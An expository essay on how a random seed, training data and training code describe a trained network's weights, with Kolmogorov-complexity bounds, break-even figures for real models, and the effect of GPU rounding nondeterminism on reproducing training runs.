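# Describing trained neural network weights by random seed, training data and training code

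## Weights, training runs and description length

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights by working through examples. The trained weights are saved in a file, and anyone with that file and the network's formula can run the network. A network with a billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 16 billion bits, or two gigabytes. Large language models are hundreds of times bigger.

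Someone can share a trained network by copying the file of weights, or by sending the training data, training code and random seed so that the receiver can train it again. If the second run repeats the first exactly, it produces the same weights. The data, code and seed are then a description of the weights, and the length of any description is an upper bound on how much information the weights can hold. Making this precise requires some information theory and theory of computation.

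### What goes into a training run

A run starts from initial weights, usually small random numbers. The training program takes a batch of examples, say a few hundred images with their labels, and computes how badly the current network does on them, a number known as the loss. It then works out, for each weight, which small change would lower the loss, and moves every weight a little that way. In plain gradient descent, the simplest version, one update reads

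θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

where θₜ is the full list of weights after t steps, Bₜ the batch, L the loss, ∇L the list of its slopes (one per weight) and η the step size. The program repeats this with new batches thousands or millions of times. Most optimizers in use replace the plain slopes with running averages of past slopes, but those averages depend only on earlier weights and earlier batches, so nothing new enters the run through them.

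The final weights therefore depend on the initial weights, the batches and their order, and the update rule with its settings, including the step at which it stops. Setting the initial weights and shuffling the examples both require random-looking numbers. In practice, a pseudorandom generator computes all the random-looking numbers in the run deterministically from one short number, called the seed. The training code is the program that computes the weights from the seed and the data. It specifies the architecture, the optimizer, the hyperparameters (such as step size and batch size) and the stopping step. The seed, training data and training code together make up the run description.

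Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, build a communication protocol on this. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on an architecture, initial weights, an optimizer and its settings, and both hold the same unlabelled inputs. Once Bob has received the labels from Alice he can run the training himself, and he ends up with Alice's weights although she never sent him one. (Real hardware does not always repeat a computation to the last bit, which is a separate and rather troublesome matter.)

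### Kolmogorov complexity

The description length of an object is the number of bits in a message from which an agreed decoder can rebuild the object exactly. The decoder must be agreed on before the object is known. Otherwise, as Grünwald (2004) points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, one can always invent a code in which the message for a given string is the single bit 1. Similarly, a decoder that already contained a network's weights could rebuild them from one bit.

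Each message must also indicate where it ends, so that a receiver who gets a seed, a program and a dataset in one stream can separate them. Stating the length of an n-bit string before the string itself does this and adds only about 2 log₂ n bits, or roughly 70 bits for the two-gigabyte file.

The least restrictive decoder is a general-purpose computer, and the message is a program for it to run. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints x and then stops. If the program may also read another string, y, the shortest one can be shorter. Its length, not counting the bits of y, is the conditional complexity K(x|y). If y is x written backwards, K(x|y) is small no matter how large K(x) is, because a program that reverses its input is short.

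Switching programming languages changes the K of an object x by at most a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give the standard argument in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. Putting a Java-to-LISP compiler, written in LISP, in front of the shortest Java program for x produces a LISP program for x. The LISP complexity therefore exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of the compiler, and the same argument works with the languages swapped. The compiler's length doesn't depend on x, but it can be large, which makes K a poor measure for short objects. A ten-megabyte compiler is far longer than a 200-bit string, but only half a percent of the size of a two-gigabyte weight file.

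No program computes K. Bédard (2025) proves this in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* with an argument that resembles the paradox of the smallest number that nobody can describe in twenty syllables. Suppose a program M did compute K(x) for every x. Then another program could use M to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is above 2,000 bits. If M and the loop take up 1,000 bits and the threshold takes about 23 more, this program of some 1,023 bits would print a string that no program of 2,000 bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. If M is longer, a higher threshold leads to the same contradiction, because the number of bits needed to write the threshold grows only with its logarithm.

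Bédard also proves Chaitin's theorem. Every sound system of axioms has a limit, roughly the length of the system's own description, and cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above that limit. If the usual axioms of set theory took 5,000 bits to state, then nearly all strings of 6,000 bits would have complexity above 5,000, but set theory could not prove this for any of them. So nobody will prove from those axioms that a given weight file takes anything close to two gigabytes to describe.

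Upper bounds, on the other hand, are easy to find, because K(x) is at most the length of any program that prints x. A gzip-compressed file together with the gzip decompressor is such a program, so any lossless compressor gives an upper bound on K. Grünwald and Vitányi describe this as the usual practical substitute for K. However, nobody can tell in general how far the bound is above the true value.

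### Repetitive, random and pseudorandom strings

Grünwald (2007), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares several strings of 10,000 bits. One consists of 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and a one-line loop can print it. Another records 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program for it is almost certainly a print statement containing the whole string. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but far fewer short messages, so under any code only about one string in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than k bits. The chance of saving more than 20 bits on coin tosses is about one in a million.

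*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) defines a pseudorandom generator as a deterministic machine that maps a short random seed to a longer string that no efficient procedure can distinguish from true randomness. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, though much of cryptography depends on it. Ten thousand bits from a good generator look just like the coin tosses, and gzip can't compress them. Nor can it compress a billion bits, but K for that output is at most the length of the seed, the generator and the number "one billion", perhaps a few thousand bits in all. A network's initial weights are a string of this kind.

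Practical compressors also fail to exploit simpler regularities. Goldberg and colleagues mention the string made by writing the binary numbers 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on one after another. The pattern is simple enough for a child to continue, but LZ78, a classic compression algorithm, does not compress the string even in the limit of infinite length.

### From a predictor to a code

Most data lies somewhere between the loop and the coin tosses. Another string in Grünwald's comparison has 2,000 ones and 8,000 zeros in no evident order. Describing it by its position in a list of all strings with those counts takes about 7,213 bits. It can also be encoded using a predictor that gives each 1 a probability of 0.2 and each 0 a probability of 0.8. An ideal code uses log₂(1/p) bits for a symbol of probability p, so each 1 takes 2.32 bits and each 0 takes 0.32, for nearly the same total of 7,219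 bits.

The rule holds because short messages are scarce. A code in which no message is the beginning of another can have two messages of one bit, four of two bits, or some mixture of lengths. In general, the sum of 2^(−length) over all messages cannot exceed 1. Probabilities cannot sum to more than 1 either, so each set of lengths corresponds to a set of probabilities. Bédard's example is a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four times 1/64. Messages of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 6 bits report the winner in 2 bits on average, while numbering the horses would take 3.

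A sender cannot transmit 0.32 of a bit, so arithmetic coding encodes the whole string at once as a position on the line from 0 to 1. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) traces the technique to Pasco and Rissanen in 1976. To encode the string 001 with the predictor above, the sender assigns 0 the lower four fifths of the current interval at each step.

- The first 0 narrows the interval from [0, 1) to [0, 0.8).
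- The second 0 narrows it to [0, 0.64).
- The 1 picks the top fifth, [0.512, 0.64).

The final interval has a width of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, which is the probability that the predictor gives to the string. The sender transmits just enough binary digits to identify a number inside the interval. The digits 1001 are enough, because every number whose binary expansion begins 0.1001 lies between 0.5625 and 0.625, which is within the interval. The message therefore takes four bits, compared with an ideal of log₂(1/0.128) ≈ 2.97. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) puts the overhead at no more than 2 bits for the entire message, even if it has a billion symbols.

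The receiver runs the same predictor and retraces the same intervals. A language model recomputes the probabilities at every step from the text so far. Its usual training loss is log(1/p) for the next token (a word or piece of a word), so one can read a compression rate from the loss without building the coder, as *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) explains. But both ends need an identical model, tokenizer and coder settings, as *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) states.

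A wrong predictor costs extra. If symbols come from a distribution P and the code suits a distribution Q, the average number of extra bits per symbol is the KL divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)).

Coding the 80/20 source as if it were a fair coin takes 1 bit per symbol instead of 0.72, a divergence of 0.28 bits. Coding a fair coin with the 80/20 code takes an extra 0.32 bits per symbol, so the order of P and Q matters. If Q gives probability zero to something that does happen, the divergence is infinite.

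### Two-part codes and the symmetry of information

So far we have assumed that the receiver already has the predictor. If it doesn't, the sender can use a two-part code, sending the model first and then the data encoded with the model's help. The total length is L(H) + L(D|H), where H is the model and D is the data. Grünwald illustrates this by fitting curves to points on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors, which take many bits to encode. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point, but describing its coefficients takes more bits than it saves. The total tends to be shortest for a curve of modest degree with small errors.

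For neural networks the first part is awkward. A billion weights written out at 16 bits cost 16 billion bits before the first symbol of data, and Yang and colleagues note that somebody has to choose the precision, which changes the trade-off. (Prequential coding avoids writing the weights down at all, by training the model while the data goes across.)

Kolmogorov complexity has a two-part form. Grünwald and Vitányi show that K(x) equals, up to a constant, the smallest combined length of a description of a machine and an input on which that machine prints x. In their example of a table of astronomical observations, the law of gravity and the starting parameters go into one part and the measurement errors go into the other. Many different splits can reach the same minimum, so the minimum does not determine how to divide the information between the parts.

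The last tool relates two objects to each other. Kolmogorov and Levin proved that

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x) = K(y) + K(x|y)

up to terms that grow only with the logarithm of the complexities, as *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) records. One half is obvious: a program for x followed by a program that gets y from x will print both. The hard half is that no other way of printing both does much better. For a two-gigabyte file the logarithm is about 34 bits, so the error terms hardly matter. Rearranged, the equation reads K(x) − K(x|y) = K(y) − K(y|x): having y saves as many bits on x as having x saves on y. This is the symmetry of information. It does rely on unlimited computing time, and Goldberg and colleagues warn that it fails in general for versions of K that put a limit on how long the program may run.

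### The claim

If training is deterministic, the seed, training data and training code together form a program that outputs the final weights. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights, K(weights), is therefore at most the combined length of all three, plus a constant. Someone who already has the data can reproduce the weights from the seed and code alone.

A network with such a short description may not be simple. The pseudorandom string also has a tiny K, yet no feasible procedure could find a pattern in it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, without using human games. The game rules and learning algorithm are short, so AlphaZero's large file of weights contains almost no information as measured by K. Yet it plays better than any human, and Finzi and colleagues think it absurd to conclude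 that it learned little or nothing.

The other question is how many of the bits in a given set of weights are memorized content and how many are learned structure. By the symmetry of information, whatever the weights contain beyond the seed and the code is information about the training data. Memorized content is information about particular examples that knowledge of their source would not supply, such as a telephone number that occurs in a single document. Learned structure is information about the regularities of the source, such as English grammar. K includes the bits of both without distinguishing between them.

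## The bound and the size of each term

Write s for the seed, d for the training data, c for the training code and w for the final weights. The bound is

K(w) ≤ K(s) + K(d) + K(c) + O(1)

and to prove it, one writes a program for w. Take the shortest programs that print c, s and d, and join them end to end in that order. In front of them put a short routine R with four steps:

1. Run the next program on the tape and store its output as c.
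2. Run the next one and store its output as s.
3. Run the next one and store its output as d.
4. Run c with s and d as its inputs, and print the result.

If training is deterministic, step 4 prints exactly w. The whole program has |R| + K(c) + K(s) + K(d) bits, so the shortest program for w can't be longer than that. The O(1) term is the length of R, which doesn't depend on the number of weights in the network.

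Hutter's (2007) guide, also titled *Algorithmic Information Theory*, defines a program as whatever the machine has read from its input by the time it halts. Every program therefore marks its own end, so R needs no separators.

If the receiver already has the data, step 3 and the program for d can go. That leaves the conditional bound:

K(w|d) ≤ K(s) + K(c) + O(1)

Having the data means having the same bytes in the same order. A receiver who has the raw web pages instead of the cleaned text also needs the cleaning program. If a neural network did some of the cleaning, the receiver needs that network's weights too, or a description of them. If training starts from somebody else's trained network instead of random numbers, the receiver also needs that network's weights, and their bits count toward the length of the description.

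Both forms are cases of a general rule, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + constant, which holds for every computable function f. Hutter calls it "information non-increase". Here f is the training code and x is the seed s and data d together, with K(x) at most K(s) + K(d) plus a constant. The proof doesn't depend on gradients or neural networks, and it applies equally to a program that sorts a list.

The proof also puts no limit on how long f runs. Hutter describes Leonid Levin's variant of K, which accounts for time by adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. The added term is tiny. *Training tokens per parameter*, a table of large language models by the research group Epoch AI, lists 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. The base-2 logarithm of that is 85. If the machine took a thousand steps for each operation, the added term would be 95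 bits.

### Training code, settings and the step count

The settings inside c need few bits. A hyperparameter such as the step size rarely needs more than 32 bits, so fifty usually fit in 1,600 bits. For a whole number T, Hutter gives the bound K(T) ≤ log₂ T + 2 log₂ log₂ T, up to a constant. For a million steps, this is about 29 bits plus the constant.

The program needs T because a run of a million steps passes through a million different sets of weights, and nothing else in the description specifies which one to output. Every intermediate checkpoint therefore has a run description almost exactly as long as that of the final weights.

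Some runs stop by a rule instead, for instance when the loss on held-out examples stops falling. The rule is short, but the held-out examples now affect the weights, so they count as data. If an engineer lowers the step size by hand during the run, or skips a batch that makes the loss jump, each intervention adds a line to c.

The rest of the program can be very short. Karpathy's *microgpt* presents a single 200-line Python file that trains a small language model without outside libraries. The file includes a tokenizer, code to compute gradients, a network like GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 language model), the optimizer and the training loop. At an assumed 50 characters per line, it is 10,000 characters, or 80,000 bits before compression. It would be far too slow for a large model. Willison (2024) reports in *llm.c* that an earlier Karpathy project, built for speed, trains GPT-2 in just over 1,000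 lines of C. At 40 characters per line, that is about 320,000 bits.

Those 1,000 lines run on top of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its graphics chips, which makes the size of the code harder to estimate. A deep learning framework installed with all its libraries can take up several gigabytes, more than the weight file of a billion-weight network, so counting all of it would make the bound useless for such a network. But a run uses only a small part of that software, and K(c) only has to cover a program that does the same arithmetic with identical rounding. The right figure could be 300,000 bits or several million, but either is tiny compared with 16 billion bits of weights.

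### What the seed replaces

In PyTorch, a widely used training library, the function *torch.seed* seeds the random number generator with a 64-bit number. According to Finzi and colleagues, the generator in JAX, another such library, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a standard cipher, using the seed as the key.

Without a seed, describing the initial weights would take many bits. *LCT* (2026) calculates that a weight drawn from a bell curve and stored in BF16 carries 10.46 bits of information. BF16 is a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. The exponent carries only about 2.5 bits of information because a few values account for nearly all cases, while the sign and the digits are close to incompressible. An ordinary compressor can therefore shrink the weights by at most about a third, and a billion of them would still fill 1.3 gigabytes.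 A 64-bit seed replaces them, together with a generator that is part of c.

*SGD Through the Lens of Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) says that a randomly initialized model has high Kolmogorov complexity, though the function it computes may well be simple. The claim of high complexity holds for weights drawn from a truly random source, such as electrical noise, but not for weights produced by a pseudorandom number generator.

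People sometimes train with several seeds and keep the best run. The winning seed then carries some information about the measure they used to compare the runs, but if they tried 100 seeds, that information is less than 7 bits.

*Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) considers a network found by guessing, where one draws random weights repeatedly until a draw fits every training example. The seed and the number of the successful draw then describe the weights, so the receiver doesn't need the training data. If one draw in 2ᵏ fits, that number takes about k bits to write down. With a generator like the one in JAX, the receiver could jump straight to the successful draw, but the sender would have to try about 2ᵏ draws to find it, which is infeasible once k reaches a few hundred.

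The seed also fixes the order of the data. A set of n examples has n! possible orders, so a truly random order costs

log₂(n!) ≈ n log₂ n − 1.44 n bits.

Recording a random order of a million examples takes about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes. A run that reshuffles the data before every pass needs a new order each time, so ten passes would take 185 million bits. *SGD Through the Lens of Kolmogorov Complexity* bases its argument on the fact that longer training uses more random bits, which with high probability cannot be compressed. If the shuffles come from a seeded generator, they add nothing to the 64 bits already counted for the seed.

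The bits needed to specify a random order of the training examples matter most for the conditional bound, where the receiver already has the data in some fixed order and needs to be told a different one. A sender who transmits the data anyway can list the examples in the order of the first pass, which adds no bits if the code compresses each example separately.

### Random initialization as contamination

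Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld (1990), in *Chaitin-Kolmogorov Complexity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, give an early version of the bound, with a separate term for randomness. They start from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and labels a new point using the stored examples closest to it. Anyone with the program and the data can build an identical classifier, so its complexity is at most that of the data plus the program.

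Random initial weights can add information to a trained neural network that is in neither the data nor the program. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld's smallest example is a single unit trained on "exclusive or", where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. No single unit can solve this. If all its weights start at zero, training leaves them there and the output is always one half. If they start at small random values, the unit can get one of the four cases right. Because the problem is symmetric, the random start decides which one, and this adds two bits to the network.

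Their general bound reads

E[C(b(d))] ≤ C(d) + C(b) + H

where C is Kolmogorov complexity, b the learning procedure, d the data and b(d) the function that the trained network computes. E denotes the average over the random choices. H is the entropy of the result, meaning the average number of bits needed to say which of the possible functions came out. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld regard H as contamination. In their view it has the same effect as adding random information to the training data, which makes the function more complex and its predictions on new inputs worse.

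One of their examples is a learner that ends up with "32 bit parity with 10,000 exceptions" after a million examples. Parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even) takes a few words to describe, but specifying which 10,000 of the 4.3 billion possible inputs are the exceptions takes about 200,000 bits. A million random examples would contain only two or three of those exceptions, so nearly all the 200,000 bits come from the learner's own random choices. A million 32-bit inputs take up far more than 200,000 bits, so K(w) ≤ K(d) + K(c) could still hold here without a term for randomness. The conditional bound fails without that term, because somebody who has the data still can't tell which exceptions the learner picked.

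As a remedy, they propose training many networks from different random starts and averaging their outputs. The average over infinitely many networks depends only on the data and the program, so H drops out and is replaced only by the short instruction to replicate and average. They tested this with 17 networks of 20 hidden units each. The task was to classify points by which side of a line they lay on, with a tenth of the labels flipped and some noise in the positions. On 1,000 test points, the single networks made 223 errors on average and the best one made 205, while the average of all 17 made 200. A network with no hidden units, which can only separate points with a straight line, made 169.

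Averaging did help, though less than choosing a suitable architecture would have. But the explanation in terms of complexity fails if the initial weights came from a pseudorandom generator rather than a truly random source, and in the simulation they almost certainly did. Each network could then be described by the data, the program and a seed, yet the 17 networks still made different mistakes. The seed adds only a few dozen bits of Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot account for the difference between 223 errors and 200.

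The evidence for the idea is stronger with a code that a computer can evaluate. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of up to eight language models and found that larger ensembles needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, despite having more weights in total.

Yang and colleagues treat leftover randomness in another way. If the seed is fixed, the weights are a function of the training set, so their entropy given that set is zero. If it isn't fixed, that entropy is positive and sending the weights takes more bits. But the receiver, who ends up with both the weights and the data, can recover the random bits used in training. The sender could have used those bits to carry another message, so bits-back coding subtracts them from the total. This leaves only the information that the weights share with the training labels.

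### Adding up the terms

With a seeded generator, the data is the only large term. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The weights take about 32 gigabytes at 32 bits each, and the 15 trillion training tokens take about 7 terabytes. The figure for the tokens must be a compressed size, since it works out at 3.7 bits per token and a token of English text is usually several characters long. The run description is then some 200 times longer than a plain list of the weights. Putting a print instruction in front of that list makes it a program for w, so K(w) is at most about 32 gigabytes however the model was trained, and the 7-terabyte bound, though correct, adds nothing.

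A smaller model with less data per weight comes closer. For example, a model might have a billion 16-bit weights and train on 20 tokens per weight, the ratio DeepMind used in 2022 for its language model Chinchilla. This example assumes the text compresses to 4 bits per token.

| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| Seed | 64 |
| Training code, settings and step count | about 320,000 |
| Training data, 20 billion tokens | 80,000,000,000 |
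| Run description in total | about 80,000,000,000 |
| List of the weights | 16,000,000,000 |

The run description is five times longer than the list. But someone who already has the data needs only the seed and code to describe the same weights, and these take about 320,000 bits, or 1/50,000 of the list's length.

Qiu and colleagues made this comparison with real models. They trained models with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens of text or images, again 20 tokens per weight, and compressed the data with the model as it trained. Even at 32 bits per weight, listing the weights would take only 3.2 billion bits, or 1.6 bits per token of data. The compressed data took more bits than that.

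### The break-even point

Let N be the number of weights, p the bits per weight, r the number of training tokens per weight and b the bits per token. The run description is shorter than the list of weights when

r·N·b + K(s) + K(c) < N·p.

For a billion weights, the seed and code add only 0.0003 bits per weight, so they can be ignored and the condition becomes r < p/b. With 16 bits per weight and 4 bits per token, the break-even point is 4 tokens per weight. Model size matters only for very small networks. Below about 20,000 weights, the 320,000 bits of code alone are longer than the list of weights.

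The rule counts distinct tokens, because a second pass over the same text changes only a number in the training code. A model trained on many passes over a small dataset can therefore be well below the break-even point, as can one that generates its own training data.

Both p and b can vary. At 32 bits per weight, the break-even point rises to 8 tokens, but a list of weights also compresses a little. *ZipNN* (2024) losslessly compressed several language models in BF16 to about 66% of their size, and models in a 32-bit format to about 83%. All the savings came from the exponents. *ZipServ* (2026) calculates about 10.6 bits per weight for Llama 3 and two other model families, which lowers the break-even point from 4 tokens to about 2.7.

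The figure of 10.6 bits is almost the same as the 10.46 bits for normally distributed random numbers, so a compressor that works on one number at a time shrinks a trained network about as much as its random starting weights.

A good compressor might achieve the 4 bits per token assumed for b. K(d) could be lower, though nobody can say by how much. For a model like the Llama 3 above, it would have to be much lower to bring the bound below the size of the weights. That model was trained on 1,875 tokens per weight, so even with 16-bit weights, its training text would have to compress to less than one bit per 117 tokens.

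At 4 bits per token, two well-known models in Epoch AI's table have run descriptions shorter than the plain list of their weights. BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022 with 176 billion weights, was trained on only 2.15 tokens per weight. Its training data comes to 1.5 trillion bits, compared with 2.8 trillion for the weights at 16 bits each, or 1.9 trillion after the compression that *ZipNN* reports for it. BLOOM's run description is therefore shorter than even the compressed weights, provided that text in dozens of languages compresses to 4 bits per token. GLM-130B, from the same year, had 3.08 tokens per weight. Its run description is shorter than the plain list of weights but would be longer than a compressed one.

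Most later models are far above the line. The table gives 214 tokens per weight for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 and 554 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, but the list has to include every weight. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had 15.5 tokens per weight, so its run description is only about four times as long as its list. Counting only the weights used for each token would give 484 tokens per weight.

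Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that the amount of training data per active weight grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, and that recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, this is 400 tokens per weight, or 1,600 bits of training data for each 16-bit number in the file.

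## When a training run can be replayed exactly

The proof of the bound assumes that running the training code on the seed and data gives exactly w every time. An idealized computer always meets this condition. On graphics chips (GPUs), where nearly all large networks train, two runs with the same seed, data and code often end with different weights. If the receiver's result differs from the sender's in a single bit, the run description describes some other network. (NNCP, a compressor whose decoder has to retrain a network identically, depends on the same condition.)

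### Rounding and the order of addition

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so a computer must round the result of nearly every operation. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, counting a leading 1 that the format doesn't store. It can therefore represent only multiples of 4 between 512 and 1,024. Suppose a program adds 512, 1.5 and 1.5 in this format.

- Starting from the left, 512 + 1.5 = 513.5, which rounds to 512. Adding the other 1.5 gives 512 again.
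- Starting from the right, 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 exactly, and 512 + 3 = 515, which rounds to 516.

Higher precision makes the discrepancy smaller but doesn't remove it. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in two orders at 32 bits, then round both sums to 16 bits. The results still differ in the last digit because the two sums fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

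Such a difference changes a gradient, which changes the next set of weights and so every later gradient. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same network on three types of Nvidia GPU, with the same software, seed and deterministic settings, and the weights drifted further apart as training went on. The final distance between them was about 1.1, compared with 133 for runs that saw the data in different orders. But a description has to reproduce every bit of the weights, so even a small difference makes it wrong.

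### What changes the order

A matrix multiplication consists of many long sums, and a GPU computes each sum in pieces. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of addition. Each thread adds up the numbers it holds, the threads in a group of 32 combine their subtotals, and then the groups combine theirs. With eight numbers and two threads, one layout computes (a+b+c+d) + (e+f+g+h) and another computes (a+c+e+g) + (b+d+f+h). Programmers choose the layout for speed, but it also determines how the sum is rounded.

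A fixed layout still gives the same bits every time, but atomic additions may not. These instructions let many threads add to one shared total without overwriting each other. The order of the additions depends on memory delays and can change between two runs on the same chip. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) names atomic additions as a common cause of varying results, mainly in the part of training that computes gradients.

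An example's results can also differ in their last digits depending on how many other examples share its batch. Nvidia's matrix library, cuBLAS, chooses a kernel (a GPU program for one operation) based on the sizes of the matrices. For small batches, libraries often use "split-K", which cuts each long sum into parts, gives the parts to different processors and adds the results. Kernels that give an example the same result regardless of batch size are called batch-invariant.

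The effect of batch size on a model's output does little harm in ordinary training, because the batch size is one of the settings. It does more harm in reinforcement learning, where the model writes some of its own training text. The software that generates the text groups requests as they come in, so the batch size varies. This can change the last digit of a probability, which can change which word the software samples. All the text after that word may be different, in which case the replay no longer has the same training data as the original run.

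Splitting a layer across several GPUs also changes the sums, because each GPU adds up its own share before they combine the results. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran the language model Qwen3-8B on 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs, and its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by more than 4%. To prevent this, they add the numbers in one fixed binary tree. Each GPU computes a branch, and the GPUs then combine their results to complete the tree, so the order of addition is the same for any of these GPU counts.

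Hardware types differ in more than the order of addition. Some compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The same seed can also produce different random numbers on different hardware. Srivastava and colleagues generated random numbers in PyTorch with the same seed on five GPU types, and the results matched for requests of up to 40,960 numbers. At 40,961, an older GPU produced different numbers from the rest. A seed therefore determines the initial weights only if the training code also fully specifies the random number generator.

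### Repeatable and reproducible runs

A run is repeatable if the same machine with the same software produces the same bits each time. It is bitwise reproducible if other kinds of hardware also produce those bits. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) call these properties determinism and reproducibility, and complain that people often confuse them.

Standard libraries can repeat results exactly, but only under certain conditions. According to Yang, Deng and colleagues, PyTorch's deterministic mode gives repeatable results only within one release on one platform, and it stops with an error at any operation that has no deterministic version. Intel's oneMKL library repeats its results only if the program, the type of processor instructions and the number of threads stay the same. Updating the GPU's driver can also change the exact bits of a result, because the driver sometimes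 does the last stage of compilation.

For Kolmogorov complexity, repeatability is enough. A repeatable machine computes a definite function, and a general-purpose computer can simulate it, however slowly. But the simulator needs to know how the machine adds and rounds. Write h for these rules. The bound is then

K(w) ≤ K(s) + K(d) + K(c) + K(h) + O(1).

The length of h doesn't depend on how long training lasts, and there is some evidence that h can be short. cuBLAS is closed-source, but Yang, Deng and colleagues worked out its arithmetic by experiment. They recorded the settings that fix the order of additions, such as where split-K divides a sum, and used them to rebuild the multiplication routines. The rebuilt routines matched cuBLAS bit for bit on three recent types of Nvidia GPU, except for one bug the researchers found in cuBLAS.

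If the run isn't even repeatable, the sender must also record what happened. Write u for the outcomes of all the roundings that the other terms leave open. For a receiver who has the data,

K(w|d) ≤ K(s) + K(c) + K(h) + K(u) + O(1).

Unlike h, u grows with every step of training. It only needs to record the resulting sum, not the order in which the threads arrived. Recording the order of a thousand threads takes about 8,530 bits, but if every order leads to one of the same 16 neighbouring sums, four bits are enough to identify the sum. The total description length is also limited, because the sender can always list the weights instead.

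### Rounding logs

Srivastava and colleagues built and measured a version of u so that an auditor could check a training company's work by repeating it on a different GPU. Both sides compute each layer in 64-bit arithmetic and round the output to 32 bits. The discrepancies between GPUs are in the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding nearly always removes them. Rounding fails when the two GPUs' values lie on either side of a rounding boundary, so the company logs which way it rounded in those cases.

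The auditor must not copy every entry. Suppose both sides round to whole numbers. If the company has 7.499 and the auditor has 7.501, the company rounds down to 7, and the auditor should copy that direction to avoid getting 8. If the company has 7.01 and the auditor has 6.99, the company also rounds down to 7, but an auditor who copied that direction would round 6.99 down to 6. The log therefore has three symbols: up, down and ignore. The company writes "ignore" whenever its value is within a set threshold of the rounded result.

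A higher threshold produces more "ignore" entries, and long stretches of one symbol compress well. The highest safe threshold depends on how much an operation's results differ between GPUs. It was 0.305 for convolutions and 0.499 for normalization layers, measured in units of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers, where the rounding boundary is at 0.5.

One training step of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, produced a log of 456 megabytes with one byte per entry. Packing five symbols into each byte reduced this to 105 megabytes. Compressing the packed file, the step at which the threshold affects its size, reduced it only to 96 megabytes. For GPT-2, the corresponding sizes were 92, 22 and 20 megabytes. Rounding to 26 bits instead of 32 allowed higher thresholds and reduced the final sizes to 91 megabytes for ResNet-50 and 18 megabytes for GPT-2.

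So the log for a single step of ResNet-50 is slightly larger than the network's whole weight file. But the auditor needed only about 25 corrections per step for ResNet-50 and 21 for GPT-2. A sender who knew exactly which machine the receiver had could run both versions and send only those corrections, using 27 to 29 bits to give the position of each. The table scales these figures to the full runs, which had about 78,000 steps for ResNet-50 and 2,150 for GPT-2.

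| Item | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| List of weights at 32 bits | 740 million bits | 3.7 billion bits |
| Training data | 1.2 billion bits, uncompressed | 4.4 million bits, at 4 bits per token |
| Complete rounding log | 60 trillion bits | 340 billion bits |
| Needed corrections only | 57 million bits | 1.2 million bits |

The complete log is useless as a description of the weights, since it is far longer than a list of them. The corrections alone are much shorter than the list. (The GPT-2 run was fine-tuning, so the receiver would need the original GPT-2 weights as well.)

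It may be possible to avoid the corrections. When Srivastava and colleagues rounded to 27 bits, the GPUs' results matched without any, and ResNet-50 was no less accurate even at 26 bits. This worked for two networks on three types of GPU, but it may not work elsewhere. Training also became slower. A ResNet-50 step took 24 seconds normally, 28 for the company keeping a log and 31 for the auditor.

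### Open-1B

Gensyn, a company that wants to train models on many people's machines, has published a whole pretraining run that anyone can check bit for bit. Its model, Open-1B, has 1.61 billion weights. Donaghy and colleagues trained it on 400 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific text, using 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs for 29.5 days. They released the final weights, the full dataset of 450 billion tokens, a checkpoint for every 100 steps of the 80,957-step run, the training code and an audit program. An auditor can replay any step on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip and compare a hash (a short fingerprint) of the result with the published one.

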